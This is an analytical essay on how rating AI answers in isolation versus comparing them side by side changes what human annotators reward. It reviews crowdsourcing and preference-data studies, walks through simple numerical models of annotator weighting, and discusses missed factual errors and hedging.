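*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) provides one rough check on the order of the predictions. The researchers asked crowdworkers to judge answers that people and a language model had written from search results. Some workers saw a pair and said, for example, which response explained things in more detail. Others saw a single response and rated it on a four-point scale from "very basic" to "very detailed". After correcting for unreliable workers, the researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

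| Quality | Agreement in isolation | Agreement in pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth of coverage** | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| **Breadth of coverage** | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| **Ease of following** | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| **Consistency of style** | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Coverage gained more than style, as the hypothesis predicts, but the differences in gain are small, and the isolated figures come from only 47 responses. In isolation, workers also didn't agree much more about style than about depth, which they should have if style were as easy to judge alone as the table of predictions assumes. Part of the reason may be that consistency of style is subtler to judge than fluency. Agreement also doesn't measure weight, since people can agree on which answer is deeper and then ignore depth in their overall verdict. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because workers would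 have had to check each response closely against its sources.

### Hard to grade is not hard to detect

*Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* distinguishes "surface-level" information, which is easy to interpret and dominates separate evaluations, from deeper information, which is easier to use in a comparison. In the paper's example, a manager judging one employee's leadership skills from past work may not know whether they are above or below average. Looking at two employees gives the manager a point of reference.

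Comparison may help less with the correctness of AI answers than this description would suggest, even though correctness is one of the least visible qualities of an answer. The manager has the employee's record and lacks only a standard for judging it, while an annotator who believes a false claim lacks the information needed to recognize the error.

Judging completeness is closer to the manager's problem. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) gave 83 students a short description of a compact car, including its price and three strengths. Some also read about another car in the same price range, with six strengths that the first description hadn't mentioned. All of them then listed the attributes that matter most in a car and rated the first car from −4 to 4.

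Students who had read about one car mostly listed the attributes in its description. They named an average of 1.53 of the three strengths it mentioned, but only 0.88 of every three attributes it left out. When they had read about both cars, the averages were 1.30 and 1.31, and the first car's average rating fell from 1.29 to 0.66. Students who saw only one car had taken their criteria from its description. Annotators who see only the polished kettle answer may likewise judge it on clarity and friendliness because those are its strengths.

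Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the car with six strengths may have lowered the other's rating simply by making it look worse. But that wouldn't explain why the students changed their minds about which attributes matter in cars generally.

In the experiment, the description of the second car helped because it mentioned things the first one left out. But if both kettle answers omit the second boil, comparing them won't remind anyone of it.

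An annotator who misses a false claim has read it and seen nothing wrong. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that someone comparing two answers full of factual statements can easily miss the false one, and may then choose by writing style. Suppose the polished kettle answer calls limescale a harmless kind of rust. If the plain answer doesn't explain what limescale is, it gives the annotator no reason to doubt the claim. But if it calls limescale a mineral deposit left by hard water, the answers contradict each other, and an attentive annotator will see that there is something to check.

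Spotting a contradiction between two answers doesn't tell the annotator which one is wrong. An annotator with no time to check the facts may side with the answer that sounds more knowledgeable. If both answers make the same mistake, comparing them won't help the annotator notice it.

### A worked example

A small model shows how much this distinction can matter. Suppose that each quality contributes the following amount to the gap between two answers' overall scores:

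contribution = detectability × slope × importance × difference

Detectability is the share of annotators who notice the true value of the quality. Slope is how strongly a noticed difference affects how good the answer seems to them, from 0 if they have no idea what a good value is to 1 if they can grade it perfectly. Importance is how much they care about the quality, and difference is how far apart the two answers are on it. A quality's weight is the product of detectability, slope and importance, and its contribution is that weight times the difference. The answer favored by the sum of the contributions is predicted to be rated higher.

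Suppose one answer is complete and the other is polished but incomplete. All annotators can see what each answer contains, so detectability is 1. Importance and difference are also 1. In isolation, annotators barely know what a complete answer would contain, so the slope is 0.2. Side by side, it is 0.9. The incomplete answer's polish is worth 0.3 in both formats.

In another example, one answer is correct and the other is polished but contains an error. Anyone who notices the error knows it is bad, so the slope is 1. Importance and difference are also 1. But only 10% of annotators notice the error in isolation, and only 20% notice it side by side. The polish is again worth 0.3.

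| | In isolation | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribution of completeness** | 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| **Complete answer against polish worth 0.3** | Loses by 0.1 | Wins by 0.6 |
| **Contribution of correctness** | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.2 |
| **Correct answer against polish worth 0.3** | Loses by 0.2 | Loses by 0.1 |

The numbers are invented, but a slope rising from 0.2 to 0.9 isn't unreasonable. In the experiment on exam scores, telling students the range made the step from 1,200 to 1,300 count more than seven times as much. In this example, comparison doubles the weight of correctness, but the answer with the error still wins.

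A contradiction between the two answers can change that. Suppose 80% of annotators notice it, and half of those look the matter up while the other half guess. The guesses cancel out on average, so correctness contributes 0.4 and the correct answer wins by 0.1.

Annotators may also mistake a false claim for useful extra information. Suppose two answers are equally polished, but one includes a false claim that makes it look half a unit more complete to annotators who believe it. In isolation, 90% believe it and completeness has a weight of 0.2, so the claim adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 to the answer's score, slightly less than the 0.1 the other answer gains from being correct. Side by side, only 80% believe it, but the weight on completeness rises to 0.9, so the claim adds 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, compared with 0.2 for being correct. Comparison makes the result worse in this case, and the model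 therefore predicts that side-by-side evaluation will sometimes favour answers with invented details over answers that leave them out.

The result also depends on whether annotators rate the answers or only choose the better one. Suppose they care three times as much about the error as in the table, so that importance is 3. If they rate both answers side by side, correctness contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, and the correct answer wins by 0.3. If they only choose, the 20% who noticed the error choose the correct answer and the other 80% choose the polished but false one. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fitted those choices exactly would score the false answer about 1.4 points higher. Each choice counts equally, even when one annotator found a dangerous mistake that the others missed. With ratings, a few well-informed annotators can pull an answer's average down, but so can careless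 or mistaken ones.

Adding up separate contributions is a useful simplification. Li and colleagues modelled preferences with a weighted sum of their 29 properties, and reproduced about 80% of the choices for most of the judges they studied, nearly all of which were language models. But a bad impression of one quality can also lower the rating of another. Hosking and colleagues showed workers answers that a model had written to a different request. The workers marked these answers as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of what the user had asked. The car experiment suggests that an attribute's importance can also depend on which attributes people have just read about.

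### The same quality, different annotators

A plumber who notices the missing soak unaided might have a slope for completeness of 0.5 in isolation instead of 0.2. Completeness would then contribute 0.5, and the complete answer would score higher than the polished one even when each is rated alone. The table's prediction of a large increase is too strong for this annotator.

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment. They had 171 students read about four attributes of a bicycle, then list what matters most when judging a bicycle. Students who knew little about bicycles named, on average, 2.31 of the attributes they had just read about and 1.00 of four others that the researchers had left out. The most knowledgeable students named 2.22 and 1.78, a gap too small to be statistically significant. Only 18 students were in that group, so the experiment can't show that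 experts are unaffected by omissions, but the result fits the idea that they bring their own list of criteria.

Giving non-experts such a list can affect their ratings much as a second, fuller description does. In a third experiment, 98 business students read about three strengths of a car, then rated the importance of either those three attributes or nine attributes before judging the car. On a scale from −4 to 4, the car averaged 1.65 among students who had considered only the three and 0.31 among those who had considered nine.

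Experts and crowdworkers also give different reasons for their choices. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) examined 50 written justifications from experts and 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers with the help of retrieved documents. The experts cited completeness as decisive twice as often as the crowdworkers did. A few web pages can help someone check an answer's claims, but they help less with noticing what an expert would have added.

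Knowledge of the subject improves detection too. A chemist is much more likely than an office worker to notice that limescale isn't rust. If 60% of chemists notice the error when they read the answer alone, correctness contributes 0.6 to the rating, which outweighs the 0.3 from polish. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers scored short answers with several major errors almost as highly for accuracy as correct ones, while experts were good at finding the errors. Hiring annotators who know the subject may therefore improve ratings of correctness more than showing the same annotators a second answer.

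Comparing answers side by side should increase the weight given to length, fluency and depth less for annotators with experience rating answers than for those without it. Experience should not reduce the increase for completeness. Hsee and colleagues cite earlier research in which varying the range of values changed people's judgments only of unfamiliar things, and the same may be true of annotators.

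Experienced annotators may also judge each answer against others of its kind. In one study that Hsee and colleagues review, people who considered two problems separately rated fishing with cyanide on coral reefs as more important than multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. People who considered both together rated myeloma as more important. The explanation is that people compare a problem seen alone with others in its category, and cyanide fishing seems serious for an ecological problem while myeloma seems minor for a threat to human health. An annotator could likewise give a mediocre legal answer a 6 because chatbots usually do worse on legal questions, and a good recipe a 5 because most recipes are good. In a side-by-side comparison, both answers respond to the same request, so the annotator holds them to the same standard.

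Experienced people also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality on a scale from 1 to 5. When they rated items one at a time, each annotator's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. If a harsh annotator rates one answer and a generous annotator rates the other, their habits can hide a real difference between the answers. The study's annotators agreed more closely on the ranking when they compared items in pairs.

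Deep expertise can even make annotators disagree more. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five specialists to judge long research reports, including some that answered questions the specialists had written on topics they knew very well. To judge coverage, each specialist had to say whether a report included everything they had expected. One specialist's overall rankings most closely followed their scores for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on relevance and on whether citations supported the claims. When a language model disagreed with the specialists about which passages were irrelevant, they accepted its answer less often on their own topics than on topics merely close to their field, and more often treated the disagreement as a matter of opinion.

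Five people are too few to show how experts differ. But a rater who knows what they consider a good value can give a quality weight in isolation, even if no one else shares their standard. A developer should therefore answer the four questions for the people who will do the judging and for each kind of request they will see. A nurse may be able to grade a single answer about wound care but need a second answer to notice what is missing from advice about a tenancy agreement.

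## Experiments that rate and compare the same answers

The most direct way to check these predictions is to have people both rate and compare the same AI answers. Bansal and colleagues did this with 500 pairs of answers in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. The result is early, and the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small, weak open model, and averaged only about 50 words.

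Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and either chose one or called the two equal. Four workers judged every item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three. They averaged the ratings and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. For comparisons, they took the majority vote. The answer with the higher rounded rating counted as the winner of its pair, and equal ratings counted as a tie.

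Ratings and comparisons led to the same verdict on 40.6% of pairs. At face value, switching from one format to the other would change most of the training labels.

### What the 60% consists of

The table shows how the verdicts from the two formats combine, as percentages of all pairs.

| | Comparisons: tie | Comparisons: answer 1 | Comparisons: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
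| **Ratings: answer 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: answer 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons agree in the cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which accounts for about three quarters of the disagreements. The two formats favored opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs.

Rating and side-by-side comparison both produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in 34% of those, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 34% figure comes from only about 207 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 41%.

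Some of the overall agreement is also luck. Ratings tied on 40.8% of pairs and favored answers 1 and 2 on 29.1% and 30.0%. For comparisons, the corresponding shares were 30.9%, 32.0% and 37.1%. If the verdicts in one format had nothing to do with those in the other, they would still match on a share of

0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33

The actual figure of 40.6% is higher than that, but not by much.

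The number of ties depends heavily on procedure. Rounding turns averages of 4.67 and 5.33 into a tie at 5. The workers who compared answers had a tie option labelled "Use Sparingly", while those who rated them couldn't avoid ties on purpose, because they saw only one answer at a time. These rules would have produced some mismatches between ratings and comparisons even if both groups had valued the same things.

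### Noise or a change in weights

Two panels of annotators will disagree on some pairs even when both use the same format, because people differ and one person doesn't always give the same verdict twice. To measure how much disagreement a change of format adds, a researcher has to repeat at least one format on the same pairs and count how often the verdict changes. Bansal and colleagues didn't do this, so nobody can separate noise from a change in how annotators weigh the qualities of a response.

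The published data fit two explanations of the 34% of conflicting winners. The first is that one answer in each pair is better by a standard both panels share, and each panel picks it 78% of the time, with independent mistakes. The panels would then pick different winners in 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 34% of pairs, even if the format had no effect. The second is that each panel would repeat its verdicts exactly if asked again, so every conflict comes from the format or from having different people on the two panels.

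The paper's closest thing to a repeat is a check of how well a fourth worker agreed with the other three. For comparisons, agreement was 62.7%, under a rule that gives half a point when only one of the two verdicts is "equal". By the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons in the table above is 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%. Ratings therefore agreed with comparisons about as well as one worker's comparisons agreed with those of three others.

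This is only a rough guide. Three workers' combined verdict should be steadier than one worker's, so if only noise separated the formats, they should probably have matched better than they did. The rule is also lenient, since unrelated verdicts would score about 56%. But the result suggests that much of the 60% is the ordinary disagreement found within a single format.

Bansal and colleagues point out that ratings and comparisons conflicted more often on close pairs. The ratings of the two answers differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats picked the same winner, and by 1.28 when they picked different winners. Noise would produce this pattern, but so would a change in how annotators weigh different qualities, because a small change in weights can only change the winner of a close pair. They also repeated the calculation with different sets of three workers and found that the rate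 of disagreement hardly changed. This shows that the rate is stable, but the individual verdicts may not be, because random verdicts would also disagree at a steady rate.

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked crowdworkers how faithfully AI-written summaries reported news articles. When 43 workers repeated judgments a week later, their new ratings differed from their old ones by an average of 0.92 points on a five-point scale.

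Suppose that the raters of Alpaca's answers were equally inconsistent, that their errors followed a bell curve, and that one answer in a pair was half a point better. Before rounding, a panel of three would rate the worse answer higher about 23% of the time, and two such panels would pick different winners in about 35% of pairs. The half point is an assumption, and a five-point scale differs from a seven-point one. Still, noise as large as researchers have measured could explain all the conflicting winners.

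Comparisons can be inconsistent too. In *Compare without Despair* by Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), workers saw five pairs of summaries of the same article, each pair written by the same two models. They picked the same model every time, or almost every time, in only 46% of cases. Some of this inconsistency must reflect real differences in quality, because each pair contained new summaries.

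### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats, which removed differences between groups of annotators as a source of doubt. Thirty-three students from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. They rated each answer from 1 to 5. At another time, with the items reshuffled, they said which answer in each pair was better and by how much. Two students judged each pair.

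The table shows how often two verdicts on a pair matched, counting a tie as a verdict. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance.

| | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **One person, ratings against comparisons** | 60% | 0.50 |
| **Two people, both using ratings** | 54% | 0.38 |
| **Two people, both using comparisons** | 59% | 0.40 |

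Each student's ratings matched their own comparisons at least as well as different students' judgments matched in the same format. Changing the annotator therefore affected the judgments at least as much as changing the format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev, by contrast, report that agreement was weaker across formats than within them, and take this as a sign that the formats measure different things. But that result appeared only after they removed the pairs they call ambiguous, on which two people using the same format had disagreed strongly. Removing those pairs is bound to raise agreement within each format.

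They also found that the ambiguous pairs in one format were mostly not the ambiguous pairs in the other, and inferred that the difficulty comes more from the task than from the answers. With only two people per pair, however, some of the strong disagreement is due to chance, which would also make the ambiguous pairs differ between formats. The study still lacks a measure of how often students would repeat their own verdicts in the same format. If that were also 60%, the format would make no difference, whereas 90% would mean that it mattered a great deal.

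### Two answers on screen, each with a rating

In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues report an experiment in which annotators saw two answers together and rated each on the same 1-to-7 scale used for isolated ratings. The appendix doesn't specify whether these annotators were people or GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model the researchers also used as a judge. When the researchers converted these ratings into winners and ties, the results disagreed with those from isolated ratings on 58% of 500 pairs.

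That is almost the same rate as for choices. So if something other than noise causes the disagreement, it is more likely to be the number of answers shown than the scale. But this comparison has no repeat ratings either, and the appendix doesn't report how much of the 58% involves ties.

Bansal and colleagues don't report how often the side-by-side ratings agreed with the side-by-side choices, which would have been more informative. Annotators could see two answers in both cases. If the ratings and choices had agreed closely with each other but poorly with the isolated ratings, the obvious explanation would be the number of answers shown. If they had also disagreed with each other in 58% of cases, the obvious explanation would be noise.

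### Dense answers or accurate ones

Bansal and colleagues report in their abstract that, for a particular pair of answers, people rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one when comparing the two. If this pattern held in general, it would count against the prediction that depth matters more when people judge answers side by side.

The first worked example in the paper shows the opposite pattern. The request was for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using the word "peeling" and mentioning two people once each. Neither answer contained a blank. One was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges. The other was a little story about an orange, which ran well over the word limit and gave away its own answer. When raters scored each answer on its own, the short question got a 4 and the story a 2, and the raters listed the rules the story had broken.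 Comparing the answers side by side, two of three workers chose the story, and one of them called the short question "kind of boring in comparison".

In another example, the request was to explain what the video game series Age of Empires is, and it came with a text about the series. One answer summarized the text, while the other copied most of it. All three workers who compared the answers chose the copy because it had more detail. When the answers were rated in isolation, the copy got a 4 and the summary a 5.

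The paper prints another example in which ratings and comparisons conflict, this time over two similar one-line questions about a historical battle. One worker rejected the higher-rated question because it broke an instruction. This fits the part of the claim about accuracy, but nobody mentioned density.

These examples come from a set of 50 pairs for which workers explained their judgments, with three workers per item. Bansal and colleagues don't count how many explanations mention density or accuracy. Their only related figures are for length, which made no visible difference to ratings or comparisons. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and the average at each rating from 2 to 7 was between 45 and 50 words. Length isn't the same as density, though, and answers this short leave little room for either to vary.

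Very little evidence therefore supports the abstract's claim. The two examples that do concern density fit the opposite prediction better, because the workers who compared answers could see that one contained more than the other.

The orange example also suggests that a fault shared by both answers can't help anyone choose between them, which the four questions about a quality don't cover. One worker noted that neither answer had a blank, then decided on other grounds. Raters had only the instructions to judge against, and some marked each answer down for the missing blank. Explicit requirements may therefore count for less side by side when both answers break them. A few examples picked for a paper can't establish this, but it would be easy to test.

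### Training in one format and testing in the other

Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the feedback format used for training affects the answers users would get. They had too few human judgments to train reward models, so they trained one on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new requests.

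People judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some judges compared the two directly, and others rated answers individually. A tie counted as half a win. When judges compared answers directly, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to a random answer's win rate under the same test.

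| Source of the training labels | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings** | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| **Comparisons** | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The reward model trained on comparisons had a clear advantage when people compared answers, but not when they rated them. Bansal and colleagues say that each kind of test favors the reward model trained on the same kind of data. That claim is too strong for human ratings, where the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points and each win rate, based on 553 requests, has a margin of error of about four points. The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, and it persisted when both reward models used the same training formula.

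This result is some evidence that the formats differ by more than noise. Random errors in the labels make a reward model worse, but they don't explain why a 5.9-point advantage appears in one kind of test and vanishes in another. Ties probably don't explain it either. Ratings produce more ties, and each tie pulls a win rate towards one half, but this should also have shrunk the gain from training on ratings, which stayed at about five points. The margins of error are so wide that this argument is no more than suggestive.

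It is already a practical problem for developers, though, because a team that both trains and tests with comparisons may see an improvement that would not show up if people read the answers one at a time, as most users do.

### Judging one quality at a time

Even a perfect repeat of this experiment wouldn't show which quality had begun to count for more, because an overall verdict combines them all. Researchers who study automatic summaries have collected both ratings and comparisons of single qualities, but they mostly report agreement between annotators, which doesn't measure how much each quality affects an overall verdict.

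In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had crowdworkers judge the coherence and repetitiveness of five summaries of each of 100 news articles. Some workers rated each summary from 1 to 7, and others ranked the five. Tang and colleagues studied factual consistency, which is whether a summary matches its article. Their workers either rated four summaries of an article from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least consistent. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa.

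| Quality | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherence** | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| **Repetition** | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| **Factual consistency, where most summaries were consistent** | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| **Factual consistency, where summaries varied widely** | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The evaluability hypothesis would predict this difference between coherence and repetition. Coherence is a matter of degree, and few people know how coherent a summary usually is. The best amount of repetition is obviously none, and a reader can recognize repetition without seeing another summary. Steen and Markert note that Novikova and colleagues, who developed a ranking-based method called RankME, had similar findings in 2018.

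There is a simpler explanation for the low agreement on repetition in rankings, however. Most of the summaries contained no repetition, and the workers weren't allowed to declare ties, so they had to rank summaries that didn't differ on this quality. Some complained that this was difficult. A developer who forces a choice on every pair will have the same problem whenever both answers are equally good on the quality being judged.

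For factual consistency, rankings helped most when the summaries were close in quality. But when Tang and colleagues used a ten-point rating scale instead of a five-point one, agreement rose from 0.04 to 0.13 on the summaries that were mostly consistent, and from 0.22 to 0.30 on the others, where it was higher than with rankings. Much of the apparent benefit of comparison may therefore come from the five-point scale being too coarse. The five-point scale in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data was also too coarse.

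In both studies, the same worker judged all the summaries of an article in one batch, so someone rating the fourth summary could remember the other three. The results may therefore understate how much it helps to see summaries side by side.

The two formats usually rank whole systems in much the same order. In both formats, Steen and Markert's workers ranked the same summarizer first for coherence and the same one last. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 human judgments of 30 language models in ten Indian languages, and found similar trends in the rankings from comparisons and from single ratings. Either format may therefore be enough for someone who only wants to know which model is better. But a model that beats another on every quality will rank higher however those qualities are weighted, so similar rankings don't show that annotators give the qualities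 the same weights in both formats.

### When the second text points to an error

Translation allows a cleaner test of how the number of texts shown affects judgments, because annotators can do exactly the same task whether they see one text or two. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark the errors in machine-translated news and record the type and severity of each. The translators saw either one or two translations of a passage at a time, and the same three people judged each translation in both conditions.

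Two translation systems often make the same mistake in the same passage. When translators saw one translation at a time, they often marked the error in one system's output but not in the other's. They marked such errors consistently in only 27% of cases from Chinese to English and 45% from English to German. When they saw the translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%.

Seeing the translations together can't explain all of this improvement. Song and colleagues collected the isolated judgments in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, and consistency also rose between translations that never appeared on screen together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. The researchers suggest that working side by side sharpened the translators' standards in general, but another year of practice might have had the same effect. Subtracting this general rise leaves about 21 percentage points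 for Chinese to English and 16 for English to German as the effect of seeing two particular translations together.

The translators also marked more major accuracy errors when they saw translations side by side, though only from Chinese to English. They had previously classed some of these as problems of style or terminology. But when Song and colleagues checked 50 passages, they found many accuracy errors that the translators hadn't marked at all when judging translations in isolation. The passages came from the system with the largest increase, so the sample probably overstates how common this was.

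This fits the prediction that correctness gains more weight when two answers contradict each other. Two translations of a sentence should mean the same thing, so any difference in meaning suggests that at least one is wrong, and a translator can check both against the original. Two chatbot answers rarely correspond this closely, and there is usually no original to check them against.

A second text can also show readers what good work looks like. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowdworkers and English teachers judge stories written by people and by language models. The teachers could tell the two kinds of story apart, but the crowdworkers couldn't, even after strict screening. The crowdworkers judged better when they saw a model's story alongside a human one, which helped them calibrate their ratings.

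People in this experiment gave ratings whether they saw one text or two, so the improvement doesn't depend on asking them to choose. The result also fits the idea that comparison matters most to people who lack a standard of their own, since the teachers managed without it. But the second text was always a human story, and models then wrote much worse fiction than they do now. Two mediocre answers from the same chatbot would give an annotator a much poorer standard.

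### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies uses chatbot answers that differ in one known quality, such as a missing step, and varies both how many answers people see and how they reply. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such experiment with human annotators, but these searches were limited, and one may exist elsewhere, such as in a psychology journal.

Several datasets that look suitable, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference, contain no ratings of answers shown alone. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* by Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), three people rated AI-written stories on five qualities, including originality and structure, and others said which story they preferred, but both groups saw two stories at once. The human raters in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing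 Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also scored relevance and fluency with both answers in view.

Other studies showed annotators texts both singly and in pairs, but asked about different qualities in each format. In *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories assembled from fragments of human writing, annotators judged relevance and coherence one story at a time, then plot, creativity and use of language in pairs. Watts and colleagues asked about hallucination and language quality only when annotators saw a single answer, and asked only which answer was better when they saw two.

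Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, showed annotators two answers to different requests and asked which one dealt better with its own request. This format lies between rating an answer alone and comparing two answers to the same request. For summaries of online posts, agreement between annotators was 62%, compared with 69% when both summaries were of the same post. For answers to general questions, agreement was 69% when the questions differed and 70% when they were the same. Also having annotators rate each answer alone would show how much of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing any second answer, and how much from seeing another answer to the same request.

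## Why annotators miss errors and dishonesty in either format

Unlike the translators, people who judge chatbot answers rarely have an original text to check against. To recognize a false statement, they have to know the subject, take the time to look it up, or read evidence they've been given. Otherwise they can't tell it from a true one, whether they see one answer or several.

Dishonesty can be even harder to spot than factual errors. An annotator can look up whether limescale is rust. But to tell whether an answer was overconfident, they would also need to know how often the model gets such questions wrong, and they rarely know that.

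### Factual errors that crowdworkers missed

The most detailed study of missed errors dates from 2023, and the models it used are old. Hosking and colleagues collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some by people but most by four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked them for ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to be a person or to do things a chatbot can't
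- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- false statements
- misrepresentation of the request
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten kinds had an effect. Refusals lowered scores the most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. The other four kinds were too rare for the regression to detect much effect.

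The low weight of false statements could mean that people don't mind them or that they don't notice them. Some workers checked for errors before giving an overall score, and their scores followed almost every kind of error more closely than the other group's did, which suggests that people don't notice errors unless they look for them. However, one person's answers to two questions also tend to agree. The true weight of false statements may also be higher than the estimate, because workers agreed less about them than about any other kind of error, and a regression underestimates the effect of anything measured unreliably.

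In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. They also checked about 60 of the answers in each style themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Answers in which crowdworkers found a false statement | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| **No instruction about style** | 4.3% | 20.3% |
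| **Assertive** | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found false statements in less than a tenth as many assertive answers as the researchers did, but in more than half as many cautious ones. The researchers checked so few answers that the difference between their figures of 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers, and they acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. Four workers judged each answer and the most common verdict was used, so an error that only one of them noticed didn't count in the results. These limitations don't come close to explaining the gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers.

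Workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median worker earned just over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes to check both answers for several kinds of error.

Both groups of workers saw two answers to the same request and scored each one separately. The study therefore shows that people can miss most errors with a second answer in view, but not how many they miss when they rate answers in isolation.

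### What a second answer reveals

If an annotator doesn't know what limescale is and can't look it up, how much a second answer reveals depends on what it says about the same point.

| What the two answers contain | What the annotator can infer |
|---|---|
| **One calls limescale a mineral deposit, the other calls it rust** | At least one is wrong, but not which |
| **One calls it rust, the other calls it soap residue** | At least one is wrong, but not that both are |
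| **Both call it rust** | Little or nothing, though the agreement is reassuring |
| **One calls it rust, the other doesn't explain what it is** | Nothing, and the false claim may look like useful extra detail |

The annotator can't distinguish the top two situations. If both answers are wrong in different ways, a forced choice rewards whichever mistake sounds more plausible. An annotator may also think that two correct answers contradict each other, for example because they don't know that chalk is mostly calcium carbonate.

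A contradiction should make the annotator trust both answers less. Suppose each answer is right on a given point 80% of the time, independently of the other, and two wrong answers make the same mistake a fifth of the time. If the answers agree, there is a 99% chance that they are right. If they disagree, the chance that a particular one is right falls to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.45

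An annotator who rates both answers can record this doubt by lowering both scores. One who has to choose between them can't.

The assumption of independence often fails because developers commonly take both answers from the same model. If a model has learned that limescale is rust, it will probably make the same mistake twice, so agreement between its answers will be much weaker evidence that they are correct than the calculation would indicate.

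Even when mistakes are independent, most of them may go unchallenged because the other answer doesn't mention the point. Suppose it does so 30% of the time. With the numbers above, it then contradicts a false claim in 96% of cases. If 80% of annotators notice the contradiction and half of those look it up, the second answer leads them to discover

0.3 × 0.96 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12

or about 12% of the errors. The inputs are invented, but every step has to succeed, so the result will usually be small.

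### Admitting uncertainty

Honesty includes admitting uncertainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how people react when an AI does this. They showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on nearly 90% of answers that opened with certainty, but only about 10% of those that opened with doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of answers with plain openings such as "The answer is", so they treated an answer without a hedge as a confident one.

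Hedges are useful if they mark the AI's errors. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the AI contributions that were wrong, and acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty estimates, acceptance of the unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%.

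To see what annotators reward, Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in four preference datasets, one of them synthetic. Doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strong certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%, respectively. Annotators chose plain statements a little more often than either, so they seem to dislike doubt rather than like emphatic certainty.

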